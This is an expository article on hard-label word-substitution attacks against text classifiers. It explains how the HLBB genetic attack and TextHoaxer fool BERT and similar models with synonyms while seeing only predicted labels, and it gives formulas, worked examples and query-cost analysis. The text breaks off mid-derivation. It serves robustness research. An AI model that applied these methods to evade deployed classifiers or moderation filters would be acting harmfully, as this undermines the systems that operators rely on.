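# Hard-label word-substitution attacks on text classifiers

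## What the attacker sees, changes and measures

A text classifier assigns a passage to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for a film review, or sport or business for a news story. A word-substitution attack makes the classifier give a wrong answer by replacing some words with near-synonyms, so that a human reader would still choose the original class. The attack is *hard-label* if the attacker can submit texts and see only the predicted class, not the classifier's confidence. The classifier under attack is the *victim model*. An *adversarial text* is an altered text that the victim model gets wrong although it got the original right.

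Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020) were, to their knowledge, the first to study this setting for language. Their paper, *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, gives a three-word example. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that researchers often train further as a classifier, labelled the review "Highly watchable stuff" positive. It labelled the review negative when "Exceedingly" replaced "Highly", though hardly any reader would take the new version for a complaint. The classifier was fairly accurate, labelling about 86% of unaltered short film reviews correctly in the same tests.

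### What the attacker can observe

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute its gradients, the derivatives that show how the model's error would change if the input moved slightly. HotFlip, an early attack on text, uses gradients to find the character change that raises the error most. A soft-label attacker cannot see inside the model but receives a confidence score for each class, such as 97% positive and 3% negative. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model to imitate the target, attacks the substitute, and then tries the resulting texts on the target. This requires suitable training data, and the texts often fail to fool the target. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) took long film reviews that fooled one of three models and gave them to the other two, which still classified between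 75% and 90% of them correctly.

The hard-label attacker sees only the predicted class. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) argued for studying this setting in image classifiers because deployed systems rarely expose scores, and because a defence that merely hides or scrambles the gradient can make a model look robust when it is not. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) repeat the first reason for text, writing that most commercial interfaces return no confidence scores.

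The loss of the scores matters because the standard soft-label attacks depend on them at nearly every step. TextFooler, the attack that Jin and colleagues introduced, begins by asking which words the prediction rests on. It deletes each word in turn and records the drop in confidence:

importance of wᵢ = F(x) − F(x without wᵢ)

Here F is the model's score for the correct class, and the formula has an extra term for deletions that change the class. With invented numbers for the review above, if the positive score is 0.97 for the full text, 0.55 without "watchable" and 0.96 without "stuff", the importances are 0.42 and 0.01, and the attack starts with "watchable". An attacker who sees only the class gets "positive" all three times and can't rank the words. This attacker sees a difference only when deleting a single word changes the class.

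TextFooler also uses the scores to pick each replacement. If none of a word's synonyms changes the class, it keeps the one that lowers the confidence most and goes on to the next word. These drops in confidence add up over successive substitutions, but an attacker who sees only the class label can't observe them.

Jin and colleagues tested how much the word ranking matters by choosing the words to change at random, keeping the share of changed words and the method of choosing synonyms the same. BERT's accuracy on the attacked short film reviews was then 68.3%, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. On news items it was 80.8%, compared with 12.5%. The random version could still use scores to choose synonyms, so an attacker who followed the same plan with only labels would probably do worse than the random version.

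### The problem stated formally

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *HQA-Attack*, give a compact statement of the task. Write the original text as x = [w₁, …, wₙ], the altered text as x′, and the class that the victim model returns as f(x). Each word wᵢ has a synonym set S(wᵢ), the list of its permitted replacements, which includes wᵢ itself so that a word may stay as it is. With the limit on queries that Guo and colleagues add, the attacker has to

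maximise Sim(x, x′)

subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x), each word of x′ drawn from the matching S(wᵢ), and at most η queries.

Sim is an automatic score of how close two texts are in meaning. The attack succeeds if the victim model predicts any wrong class. The *query budget*, η, is the number of times the attacker may query the victim model for a prediction on one text. Guo and colleagues count every query, including those used to find a first adversarial text. They allow 50 to 150 queries for a 20-word review and 400 to 1,000 for one of about 215 words.

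In *TextHoaxer*, Ye, Miao and colleagues introduced a query budget to hard-label text attacks because real systems limit how often a user may query them. Operators may charge for each request and can treat a stream of nearly identical inputs as a sign of fraud.

The condition f(x′) ≠ f(x) makes the problem difficult because it is either met or not met. Maheshwary and colleagues build it into the objective by adding 0 to the similarity if the text is adversarial and minus infinity if it is not. Suppose that an attacker replaces four words in turn and the hidden positive score falls from 0.97 to 0.80, 0.66, 0.52 and 0.48. A soft-label attacker would see the score fall with each substitution, but a hard-label attacker sees the class stay "positive" three times and flip at the fourth, so it can't use the usual method of following a slope downhill. Useful information exists only near the *decision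 boundary*, the divide between texts that receive one class and texts that receive another. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025), a recent work on images, starts from the same difficulty.

Hard-label attacks on images came before those on text. They start from an image that the model already misclassifies and move it towards the original. Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack starts from random pixels, takes small random steps along the boundary with a slight pull towards the original, and keeps each step only if the image remains misclassified. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) uses binary search to find how far one can travel from the original in a given direction before the class changes. This distance usually varies smoothly with the direction, so numerical methods can minimise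 it. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) sends many slightly displaced copies of a boundary image to the model, marks each +1 or −1 according to the class returned, and averages the displacements with those signs to estimate the direction of the gradient. All three methods rely on images being continuous, or nearly so. A half-and-half blend of two images is another image, but there is no word halfway between "highly" and "exceedingly", so a binary search has no midpoint to query. A very small displacement usually changes no word at all. The image attacks also used far more queries than text attacks do, with Cheng and colleagues reporting averages of 71,100 and upwards for ImageNet photographs. Most hard-label text attacks still follow the same order, beginning with random synonyms that flip the class and then putting original words back.

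With no slope to follow, the attacker has to search among combinations of substitutions. A text with m replaceable words and k synonyms for each has (k + 1)ᵐ possible versions. A short review with ten replaceable words and 50 synonyms for each has 51¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷. Each additional replaceable word multiplies the total by 51, so the count grows exponentially with length. Just choosing which words to change in a text with a hundred replaceable words gives 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possibilities. Guo and colleagues accept that an ideal attack would consider all combinations of positions and that enumerating them is infeasible.

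The attacker can compute Sim without querying the victim model, using a separate, publicly available model on their own machine. Only checking whether the class has changed requires a query. An attacker with 50 candidate synonyms for one word can therefore sort them by similarity and submit them in order, starting with the most similar. If the third candidate is the first to keep the text adversarial, the attacker has found the best of the 50 in three queries. The attacks differ largely in how well they use such local calculations to save queries.

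### Where the synonyms come from

Most of these attacks take their synonyms from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers (a vector) so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. Ordinary embeddings are an unsafe source of synonyms because opposites also occur in similar contexts. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) show in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* that the nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, include "pricey" and "costly" but also "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Swapping "expensive" for "inexpensive" in a restaurant review would change its meaning, so a change in the classifier's answer would be correct.

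Their remedy, *counter-fitting*, adjusts existing vectors with the help of lists of known synonyms and antonyms. It measures the distance between two words as one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and it minimises the sum of three penalties:

- a penalty for each pair of antonyms closer than a distance of 1, the distance at which their vectors stand at right angles;
- a penalty for each pair of synonyms that grows with the distance between them;
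- a penalty for pushing a word away from its original neighbours, which preserves what the vectors had already captured from large bodies of text.

Mrkšić and colleagues drew 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs from two lexical databases, for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. After counter-fitting with these pairs, the neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford", and "west" was no longer a neighbour of "east". The starting vectors had ranked the pairs "dinner"/"breakfast" and "groom"/"bride" as far too similar, and counter-fitting corrected the first but not the second.

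To build a synonym set, Maheshwary and colleagues take a word's 50 nearest neighbours among the counter-fitted vectors and discard those with a different part of speech. Jin and colleagues do the same but also require a cosine similarity above 0.7, which removes distant neighbours of words that have few real synonyms. Both leave stop words such as "the" unchanged. These filters do not distinguish between a word's senses, because each word has a single vector. In one example that Jin and colleagues report, their attack replaced "shows" with "testify" in "One man shows the ransom money to the other".

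### How researchers score an attack

Suppose that a test set has 1,000 reviews, that the victim model classifies 860 of them correctly, and that the attack finds an adversarial text for 774 of those. The *attack success rate* is 774 / 860, or 90%. The *after-attack accuracy* is what remains to the model once every successfully attacked review has given way to its adversarial version: 86 correct answers in 1,000, or 8.6%. One figure follows from the other, since

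after-attack accuracy = original accuracy × (1 − success rate).

TextFooler's reduction of BERT from 86.0% to 11.5% on short film reviews thus corresponds to a success rate of about 87%.

The *perturbation rate* is the share of a text's words that differ from the original. Changing three words gives a rate of 15% in a 20-word review and 1.4% in a 215-word review. Maheshwary and colleagues discard adversarial texts with a rate above 25%.

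*Semantic similarity* (Sim) is usually measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a whole text into one long vector. The score is the cosine between the vectors of the original and altered texts. For toy vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96, and identical texts score 1. A high score may not mean that a reader would find the same meaning in both texts. The score is also strongly correlated with the perturbation rate. A straight line relating the two accounted for 94% of the variation in Jin and colleagues' classification results and 97% in their entailment results. When one attack does better than another on both measures, this should therefore largely count as one improvement.

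Some papers also measure fluency. Guo and colleagues use LanguageTool, an automatic checker, to count the grammatical errors an attack adds, and the language model GPT-2 to compute *perplexity*. A perplexity of 200 means that the next piece of text was, on average, as hard for the model to predict as a choice among 200 equally likely options. Clumsy text tends to score higher because it is harder to predict. They also report a *consistency rate*, the share of adversarial texts that GPT-4o, a later and much larger OpenAI model, still classifies correctly.

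The quality measures mean little without the success rate, because researchers average them over successful attacks only. In Guo and colleagues' tests on short film reviews, TextFooler, limited to 50 queries per text, changed a modest 11.4% of the words. But it succeeded on only 13.7% of the reviews, presumably the easiest to flip. Guo and colleagues therefore exclude from their quality comparison any attack whose success rate is more than 20% below the others.

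### The datasets

Papers on these attacks use a small group of public datasets for testing. The lengths below are averages from Maheshwary and colleagues. For the two entailment datasets, the length is that of the sentence the attacker changes.

| Dataset | Task | Classes | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | sentiment of one-sentence film reviews | 2 | 20 |
| AG News | topic of news items | 4 | 43 |
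| Yahoo Answers | topic of a question with its top answer | 10 | 150 |
| Yelp | sentiment of customer reviews | 2 | 152 |
| IMDB | sentiment of full-length film reviews | 2 | 215 |
| SNLI | entailment, sentences from image captions | 3 | 8 |
| MNLI | entailment, sentences from several genres | 3 | 10 |

Maheshwary and colleagues, and later Ye and colleagues, attack the same 1,000 test texts per dataset that Jin and colleagues used, which makes their figures easier to compare. Guo and colleagues drew 500 texts of their own. The usual victim models are BERT and two older, smaller networks, WordCNN (convolutional) and WordLSTM (recurrent). For entailment, ESIM and InferSent replace WordCNN and WordLSTM.

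In an entailment task, the model receives two sentences, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and classifies how the hypothesis relates to the premise. Jin and colleagues use the premise "a kid with red hat is running". The hypothesis "a kid is running" must then be true, so its label is *entailment*. "A girl is running" may or may not be true, because the premise does not give the child's sex, so its label is *neutral*. A hypothesis that the child is standing still would be a *contradiction*. The attacker changes only the hypothesis. In one of Maheshwary and colleagues' examples, replacing "portions" with "fractions" in the hypothesis "The nation's income is divided into portions" changes BERT's prediction from entailment to neutral.

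Natural language inference limits what the attacker can change. Replacing "kid" with "girl" would pass as a mild substitution in a film review, but here it changes the correct answer. The hypotheses are also short. Changing one word in an eight-word SNLI hypothesis gives a perturbation rate of 12.5%, which would allow about 27 changes in an average IMDB review. Against BERT, TextFooler changed 18.5% of the words on SNLI and 6.1% on IMDB, or roughly one and a half words and thirteen words respectively.

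## The 2021 genetic attack

Maheshwary and colleagues posted their attack in December 2020 and published it in 2021 at AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference. They did not name it, and later papers call it HLBB (Ye and colleagues), HLGA (Liu and colleagues) or HLA (Guo and colleagues). Liu and colleagues describe it as the first hard-label attack on text, although Sachin Saxena had posted another, *TextDecepter*, in August 2020.

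In HLBB, the attacker first swaps random words for synonyms until the predicted class changes, then puts original words back for as long as the text stays misclassified, and finally runs a genetic algorithm to bring the text closer to the original in meaning. A genetic algorithm keeps a *population* of candidate solutions. In each round, or generation, it combines good candidates into new ones, makes small changes to them and keeps the best.

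Earlier soft-label attacks had already used genetic algorithms. The one in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) picks a random word, uses a language model to find replacements that fit the context, and chooses the replacement that most raises the victim model's score for the wrong class. An attacker who sees only the predicted class can't compare replacements by score. HLBB starts its genetic algorithm with a text that the model already misclassifies and maximises Sim, which it can compute without querying the model.

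### Random initialisation

The attacker picks 30% of the word positions at random and goes through them one by one, replacing each word with a random synonym from its synonym set and querying the victim model after each replacement. Earlier substitutions stay in place, and the attacker stops as soon as the predicted class changes. If the class has not changed by the last position, the attack fails on that text, since the published pseudocode contains no second attempt.

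The synonym sets are those described earlier, with up to 50 words each. Maheshwary and colleagues tested whether this restriction matters by letting the attacker draw the starting substitutions from the whole vocabulary instead. The later stages did not fully make up for the poorer start. Against BERT, the finished adversarial texts had 18.0% of their words changed on MR, compared with 10.7% when the start used synonyms, and 15.3% on Yelp, compared with 6.7%. The difference on IMDB was small (3.7% and 3.1%). Similarity fell on all three datasets.

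### Restoration

The first misclassified text usually contains more changes than it needs. A word that the attacker replaced early may have had no effect on the class, and the attacker had no way of knowing. Maheshwary and colleagues call the next stage "search space reduction". It has three steps:

1. Put each original word back on its own, leaving the other substitutions in place, and query the victim model each time.
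2. Discard the restorations that return the text to its correct class, and sort the others by the similarity of the resulting text to the original, highest first.
3. Put the words back in that order, this time cumulatively, until a restoration would return the text to its correct class. Undo that one and stop.

An invented ten-word review, "A warm, funny film with a truly moving final act", illustrates the procedure. Thirty per cent of ten words is three positions, and in this example the random choice falls on "film", "moving" and "funny", in that order. The table includes the victim model's score for "positive" to help the reader follow, but the attacker sees only the last column.

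| Query | Substitutions in the text | Hidden positive score | Class returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flick | 0.76 | positive |
| 2 | flick, shifting | 0.68 | positive |
| 3 | flick, shifting, laughable | 0.38 | negative |
| 4 | shifting, laughable ("film" restored) | 0.45 | negative |
| 5 | flick, laughable ("moving" restored) | 0.46 | negative |
| 6 | flick, shifting ("funny" restored) | 0.68 | positive |
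| 7 | flick, laughable | 0.46 | negative |
| 8 | laughable | 0.53 | positive |

Queries 1 to 3 are the initialisation. Queries 4 to 6 test each original word alone, and both "film" and "moving" pass. Suppose restoring "moving" gives the higher similarity, because "shifting" is a worse fit than "flick". The attacker restores "moving" first (query 7) and keeps it. Restoring "film" as well (query 8) makes the review positive again, so "flick" stays. The result after eight queries is "A warm, laughable flick with a truly moving final act", with a perturbation rate of 20%.

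Either of the two words could be changed back alone, but not both together. Step 1 tests only one word at a time, so the attacker has to query again in step 3 to detect this.

In general, if initialisation makes s substitutions, the two stages together use at most 3s − 1 queries: s to find the adversarial text, s for the single tests, and at most s − 1 for the cumulative tests. The last number is smaller because restoring the word replaced last always fails, as it recreates the text from just before the class changed, which the victim model had classified correctly. Query 6 therefore repeats query 2. Query 7 also repeats query 5, so an attacker who stored the answers would need only six queries here.

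The procedure stops at the first failure in step 3, so a word later in the order stays substituted even if the attacker could have restored it safely.

### The genetic search

Restoration only removes substitutions, so it can't replace "laughable" with a milder word that would also keep the review misclassified. The genetic algorithm can both remove and replace substitutions, using three operations.

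*Mutation* works on one substituted position. The attacker first restores the original word and keeps it if the text stays misclassified. Otherwise, the attacker tries every synonym in the word's synonym set and discards those that return the text to its correct class or make it less similar to the original text than it is now. The attacker then chooses the remaining synonym that gives the highest similarity.

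The attacker builds the first population by mutating the restored text once at each substituted position. The review above has two such positions, so it yields two candidates. At "flick", the original word "film" fails, but "movie" may lower the hidden score just enough (to 0.49), giving the candidate "laughable … movie". At "laughable", the word "comical" may do the same, giving "comical … flick".

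*Selection* picks two parents. The probability of choosing candidate y depends on its similarity z_y to the original text:

P(y) = exp(z_y) / Σ exp(z_k)

where the sum runs over the whole population. Candidates closer to the original are more likely to become parents, but the preference is slight. Similarities normally lie between 0 and 1, and the exponential barely separates such close numbers. With two candidates at 0.90 and 0.80, the better one has a 52.5% chance of selection and the worse one 47.5%. Most of the pressure towards better texts must therefore come from elsewhere: from mutation, which always takes the best synonym it finds, and from a rule that carries the most similar candidate over unchanged to the next generation.

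*Crossover* produces a child by choosing each word at random from one of two parents. HLBB has a population of 30, so the attacker performs crossover 29 times with the same two parents and keeps the best existing candidate as the 30th member. The attacker discards children that are no longer misclassified or that are less similar to the original text than the best candidate is. The attacker then mutates each remaining child at one random position, unless that position already holds its original word.

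Crossover can combine separate improvements from two candidates. In the example, the only new child would be "comical … movie", which is closer to the original than either parent. But both parents were only just negative, and the two milder words together bring the hidden score to 0.52, so the review is positive again and the child is discarded. The attacker has to use a query to find this out.

The attack repeats selection, crossover and mutation for at most 100 generations and mutates each position at most 25 times. Maheshwary and colleagues introduced the limit of 25 to keep the search from settling in a *local optimum*, a text that no single permitted step improves although better texts exist. Guo and colleagues write that HLBB still falls into local optima easily.

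The rules of mutation suggest one reason. Suppose that "ridiculous" lowers the hidden score a little more than "laughable" but is a little further from "funny" in meaning. With "ridiculous" in place, the attacker could restore "film", and the review would stay negative with only one word changed. But the search would first have to replace "laughable" with "ridiculous" while "flick" was still in the text, and mutation rejects that replacement because it lowers the similarity.

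### The cost in queries

Maheshwary and colleagues set no query budget, and their results tables give no query counts. The description of the algorithm nevertheless allows an upper bound. One mutation may need a query for the original word and one for each of 50 synonyms:

1 + 50 = 51 queries.

Each of the 29 children needs one query after crossover, to check that it is still misclassified, and then up to 51 for its mutation. A generation may therefore need

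29 × (1 + 51) = 29 × 52 = 1,508 queries.

Over 100 generations this would come to 150,800 queries, but the limit of 25 mutations per position keeps the attack below that figure on most texts. If the limit applies to each position over the whole run, a text with p substituted positions allows 25p mutations. An average IMDB review has about 13 substituted words after restoration, which allows 325 mutations, or at most 325 × 51 = 16,575 queries. Crossover checks add 29 × 100 = 2,900 queries and building the first population adds 13 × 51 = 663, for a total of about 20,000. Initialisation and restoration on the same review would need roughly 130 queries, since initialisation replaces about 43 words on average.

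Actual runs should use fewer queries than the bound. The part-of-speech filter leaves many words with fewer than 50 synonyms, a mutation that restores the original word ends after one query, and children that drop out need no mutation. Even so, one full generation can exceed Guo and colleagues' largest budget of 1,000 queries for a review of this length.

Some of the attack's queries could be avoided without changing the result. As described, mutation queries the victim model about every synonym and compares similarities afterwards. Sorting the synonyms by similarity first would find the same word, usually with fewer queries. Crossover is also wasteful early on. Two candidates in the first population differ at no more than two positions, so 29 crossovers can produce at most four different texts, including the two parents.

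The remaining inefficiency comes from maintaining a population of candidates. Ye and colleagues point out that the attacker repeats the same operation on different candidates, and Liu and colleagues also criticise the number of queries used on the candidate set.

### Results against BERT and other models

Maheshwary and colleagues ran HLBB on 1,000 texts from each of the seven datasets, against the five victim models and with the 25% limit on changed words. They mainly compared it with TextFooler. The table shows the results against BERT, with HLBB on the right of each pair.

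| Dataset | Original accuracy | After-attack accuracy (TextFooler / HLBB) | Perturbation rate (TextFooler / HLBB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0% | 11.5% / 7.4% | 16.7% / 10.7% |
| IMDB | 90.0% | 13.6% / 1.1% | 6.1% / 3.13% |
| Yelp | 96.5% | 6.6% / 5.2% | 13.9% / 6.4% |
| AG News | 94.2% | 12.5% / 5.8% | 22.0% / 12.2% |
| Yahoo Answers | 79.1% | 18.2% / 8.0% | 17.7% / 4.5% |
| SNLI | 89.1% | 4.0% / 5.2% | 18.5% / 16.7% |
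| MNLI | 85.1% | 9.6% / 5.2% | 15.4% / 13.5% |

On six of the seven datasets, all but SNLI, the attacker who saw only the predicted class thus lowered accuracy more than the one who saw scores, and on all seven that attacker changed fewer words. MNLI has a second test set, with sentences from genres absent from the training data. Counting it separately gives 24 combinations of test set and victim model. HLBB left the victim model with lower accuracy than TextFooler did in 18 of them, the same accuracy in two and higher accuracy in four. Its perturbation rate was lower in every combination except InferSent on SNLI.

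These figures do not support the reductions reported in the paper's summary, which are at least 32% in after-attack accuracy and 33% in perturbation rate "across all datasets and target models". After-attack accuracy was no lower in the four combinations where TextFooler did better.

The advantage does not show that labels are more useful than scores, because the two attacks also differ in their search procedures and synonym sets. TextFooler stops once the class changes, without undoing unnecessary substitutions, whereas HLBB spends most of its effort undoing them. Maheshwary and colleagues did not test a version of TextFooler with a restoration stage. HLBB also does not apply TextFooler's similarity threshold of 0.7, so it has more words that might flip the class, including some that TextFooler rejects as too distant.

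Maheshwary and colleagues also set HLBB beside other attacks:

- The 2018 genetic attack succeeded on 97.0% of IMDB reviews against WordLSTM but changed 14.7% of the words. HLBB succeeded on 99.8% and changed 2.9%.
- PWWS, which ranks words by their effect on the score and takes synonyms from the lexical database WordNet, succeeded on 43.3% of AG News items against WordCNN, compared with 99.0% for HLBB.
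- PSO, which also reads scores and searches with a population, came very close to HLBB on IMDB. Against BERT on SNLI, it succeeded less often (78.9%, compared with 94.8%) but changed fewer words (11.7%, compared with 16.7%).
- An earlier attack that needs only the class, but also needs training data for a generative network, succeeded on 69.6% of SNLI pairs against InferSent, compared with 96.6% for HLBB.

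The success rates for HLBB are slightly too high under the definition given earlier. Six of the seven rates that the paper reports equal 100% minus the after-attack accuracy, so they include texts that the victim model misclassified before the attack. On SNLI, 94.8% becomes 94.2% if only correctly classified texts count. The correction is larger for weaker victim models. On Yahoo Answers, BERT's after-attack accuracy of 8.0% gives a success rate of 89.9% rather than 92.0%.

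### What each stage contributes

Maheshwary and colleagues ran the attack against BERT without restoration, without the genetic search, and without either, to separate their effects. Each cell below gives the perturbation rate followed by the semantic similarity.

| Stages used after initialisation | IMDB | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20.1%, 0.60 | 24.3%, 0.57 | 34.6%, 0.22 |
| restoration only | 6.0%, 0.80 | 9.7%, 0.74 | 21.0%, 0.26 |
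| genetic search only | 4.2%, 0.81 | 7.2%, 0.74 | 18.0%, 0.37 |
| both | 3.1%, 0.89 | 6.7%, 0.80 | 16.7%, 0.45 |

The SNLI averages after initialisation exceed the 30% of positions that the attacker may change. Rounding probably explains this, since three words in an eight-word hypothesis make 37.5%. The averages also exceed the 25% limit, so they must include texts that the main results would exclude.

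For an average IMDB review of 215 words, the perturbation rates correspond to about 43 substitutions after initialisation, 13 after restoration and 7 at the end. Restoration removes 30 of the 36 unnecessary changes with fewer than 90 queries. The genetic search then removes about six more but may use thousands of queries. The genetic search alone gives a lower perturbation rate than restoration alone, but Maheshwary and colleagues report that skipping restoration makes the search at least five times slower on average. Without restoration, the search also tends to end in a worse local optimum, because every additional substitution adds combinations to search.

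On SNLI, restoration lowers the perturbation rate from 34.6% to 21.0% but raises similarity only from 0.22 to 0.26. The remaining substitutions are apparently those that distort the hypothesis most, and restoration can't replace them with better synonyms. The genetic search can, and it raises similarity to 0.45. It has little room to reduce the number of changes further because the hypotheses are so short.

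The SNLI texts' similarity of 0.45 is low, although human raters judged the texts much more favourably. The IMDB texts reach 0.89 partly because a long review contains many unchanged words.

### Transfer to other models

Maheshwary and colleagues also tested the finished adversarial texts on models that had not been used to produce them. The table shows these models' accuracy on the texts. Low accuracy means that the texts transfer well.

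| Dataset | Texts made against | Accuracy of other models |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | BERT | WordCNN 85.0%, WordLSTM 86.9% |
| IMDB | WordCNN | BERT 84.6%, WordLSTM 79.1% |
| IMDB | WordLSTM | BERT 80.8%, WordCNN 73.6% |
| SNLI | BERT | ESIM 53.0%, InferSent 38.5% |
| SNLI | ESIM | BERT 54.9%, InferSent 38.5% |
| SNLI | InferSent | BERT 67.4%, ESIM 69.5% |

On IMDB, the adversarial texts barely transfer. WordCNN correctly classifies 89.2% of unaltered reviews and 85.0% of the adversarial reviews made against BERT. HLBB's method makes this likely, because both later stages move the text back towards the original until the target model only just misclassifies it. Another model has a slightly different decision boundary, so the text will often fall on the correct side of it.

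Transfer is much stronger on SNLI, where InferSent's accuracy drops from 84.0% to 38.5%. The models may share more weaknesses on entailment, and some of the altered hypotheses may also have a different correct answer. In one of the paper's examples, the premise is that larger ski resorts are 90 minutes away, and the attack changes "ski resorts" in the hypothesis to "skating resorts". BERT's answer changes from entailment to neutral. A careful reader might agree with BERT, since the premise does not mention skating, and any other good model would then make the same "mistake". The transfer figures don't distinguish this case from a real weakness that several models share.

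### HLBB with a limited number of queries

Ye and colleagues were the first to test HLBB with a query budget, which they set at 1,000 queries per text. They gave every attack the same random initialisation, so the success rates were identical and only the quality of the adversarial texts could differ. The middle column below shows their results for HLBB against BERT, and the columns on either side show Maheshwary and colleagues' results with restoration alone and with the complete attack.

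| Dataset | Restoration alone | HLBB, at most 1,000 queries | HLBB, no budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 6.0%, 0.80 | 5.6%, 0.83 | 3.1%, 0.89 |
| Yelp | 9.7%, 0.74 | 10.4%, 0.72 | 6.7%, 0.80 |
| SNLI | 21.0%, 0.26 | 18.5%, 0.36 | 16.7%, 0.45 |

On the long reviews, 1,000 queries gave little or no improvement over restoration alone, which is consistent with the estimate that a single generation can take up to 1,508 queries. On SNLI, where only one or two positions remain after restoration, the genetic search made about half of its usual progress.

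The comparison is rough because the two groups averaged over different texts. Ye and colleagues report after-attack accuracies of 1.0% on MR and 1.3% on SNLI, while Maheshwary and colleagues report 7.4% and 5.2%, probably because they counted an attack as failed if it had to change more than a quarter of a text's words. If so, their averages would leave out the hardest texts and look better as a result.

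A second test, in *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), allowed 2,000 queries for sentiment and topic classification. HLBB's success rate against BERT was 77.0% on IMDB, 65.8% on MR and 54.7% on AG News, far below the original results. The query budget is unlikely to be the main cause, at least on MR, because initialisation needs only about six queries on a 20-word review, which leaves plenty for genetic search. But *TextHacker* also set the number of synonyms per word to four, apparently for every attack, and a random start has far fewer chances of flipping the class with four synonyms than with up to 50. The size of the synonym set may therefore affect HLBB's success rate more than the number of queries does, while the queries mainly determine how close the successful texts come to the original.

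Yu and colleagues also put HLBB's operations into their own attack to see which ones made it worse. On IMDB, HLBB's mutation raised the perturbation rate from 3.4% to 6.1%, while its crossover raised it only to 3.7%. Mutation also picks a position at random and can use 51 queries at a time. The attacker may use all 51 on a word that the text needs to stay adversarial, then do the same for another candidate in the population.

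## TextHoaxer: one candidate moved through embedding space

On a long review, HLBB may use up a budget of 1,000 queries before its genetic search finishes one generation. Ye and colleagues designed TextHoaxer (AAAI 2022) for budgets of this kind. They attribute HLBB's heavy query use to its genetic algorithm, which needs a large population because it cannot search effectively with a single candidate. TextHoaxer keeps one adversarial text, initialised randomly as in HLBB, and changes it repeatedly.

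Crossover needs two parents, so an attacker with a single candidate needs another way to choose the next change. Ye and colleagues adapted a method from attacks on images. The attacker estimates the direction in which the text would improve, then takes a small step that way. Small steps are possible with word vectors but not with words, so the attacker moves the vectors and turns them back into words whenever the victim model has to classify a text.

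### Substitutions as vectors

If a text has n words and each word's vector has m numbers, the vectors stacked in order form a matrix E with n rows and m columns. The altered text has a matrix E′ of the same shape. Ye and colleagues call the difference the perturbation matrix:

P = E′ − E

Row i of P, written pᵢ, is the shift from the original word to its replacement. At the start, a word the attacker has not replaced has a row of zeros.

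Take the review from the previous section, in which "laughable" had replaced "funny", and suppose that each vector has only two numbers. Let "funny" be (1.0, 1.0), "comical" (1.4, 1.1) and "laughable" (1.8, 1.4). The row for this word is then

(1.8, 1.4) − (1.0, 1.0) = (0.8, 0.4).

To turn a row back into a word, the attacker adds the shift to the original word's vector and picks the word in the synonym set closest to the result by straight-line distance. The set includes the original word. Halving the shift to (0.4, 0.2) gives the point (1.4, 1.2), which is 0.10 from "comical" and about 0.45 from each of the other two words, so the review now contains "comical". Reducing the shift to a fifth of its initial length gives (1.16, 1.08), and the closest word is "funny" again.

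Shortening a shift can thus replace a synonym with one closer to the original word, and later restore the original. In HLBB, these were two separate parts of mutation, and finding the closer synonym could take 50 queries. But the text changes only when the shifted point crosses into another word's region of the embedding space. A crossing may also return the text to its correct class, which the attacker can detect only by querying the classifier.

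### The loss

TextHoaxer looks for the matrix P that minimises a sum of three terms:

L = −λ₁ Sim(x, x′) + λ₂ Σ‖pᵢ‖² + λ₃ Σ|γᵢ|

subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x). The sums run over the words of the text. Ye and colleagues set λ₁ to 1 and both λ₂ and λ₃ to 0.1, so that similarity counts most.

The similarity term is negative because the attacker wants high similarity and a low loss. Using this term alone would be risky, because an update that aims only at similarity may alter every row of P, including the rows of words that initialisation left unchanged. Most of the text could then be different after the conversion to words.

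The term Σ‖pᵢ‖² adds up the squared lengths of the shifts, so it favours replacements whose vectors are close to the original word's. The squared length is 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.80 for "laughable" and 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.17 for "comical". One bad substitution in a 215-word review might barely change the overall similarity score, but its full squared length is added to this term.

For the last term, Ye and colleagues write each shift as a magnitude times a direction, pᵢ = γᵢρᵢ, and add up the absolute values of the magnitudes. This is an *L1 penalty*, a standard way to make most of the numbers in a solution exactly zero. It pushes values toward zero with the same strength however small they are, whereas a squared penalty pushes small values only weakly. If a word's shift has zero magnitude, the word stays unchanged.

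### Updating the direction

The attacker alternates between two kinds of update, changing the directions while the magnitudes stay fixed and then the reverse. Each update of the directions has four steps:

1. Draw a matrix U of random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero, in the same shape as P, and form V = P + βU, with β = 0.5.
2. Go back to the original text and replace its words one at a time, starting with the word that has the longest row in V. Each replacement is the permitted word closest to the shifted vector. Stop as soon as the victim model returns a wrong class, and call the resulting text v′.
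3. Compare the similarity of v′ to the original text with that of the current adversarial text x′, and estimate the gradient for each row.
4. Move each row against its estimated gradient, and shorten it a little to reduce the squared-length term.

The formulas for the last two steps are

gᵢ = −[Sim(x, v′) − Sim(x, x′)] / β × uᵢ

pᵢ ← pᵢ − η₁(gᵢ + 2λ₂pᵢ)

where uᵢ is row i of U and η₁, the step size, is 0.3.

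Suppose that the current text has a similarity of 0.60 and that the random step leads to one with 0.64. The estimated gradient of the similarity term for any row is then

g = −(0.64 − 0.60) / 0.5 × u = −0.08u.

With λ₂ = 0.1, the shift becomes

p − 0.3(−0.08u + 0.2p) = 0.94p + 0.024u.

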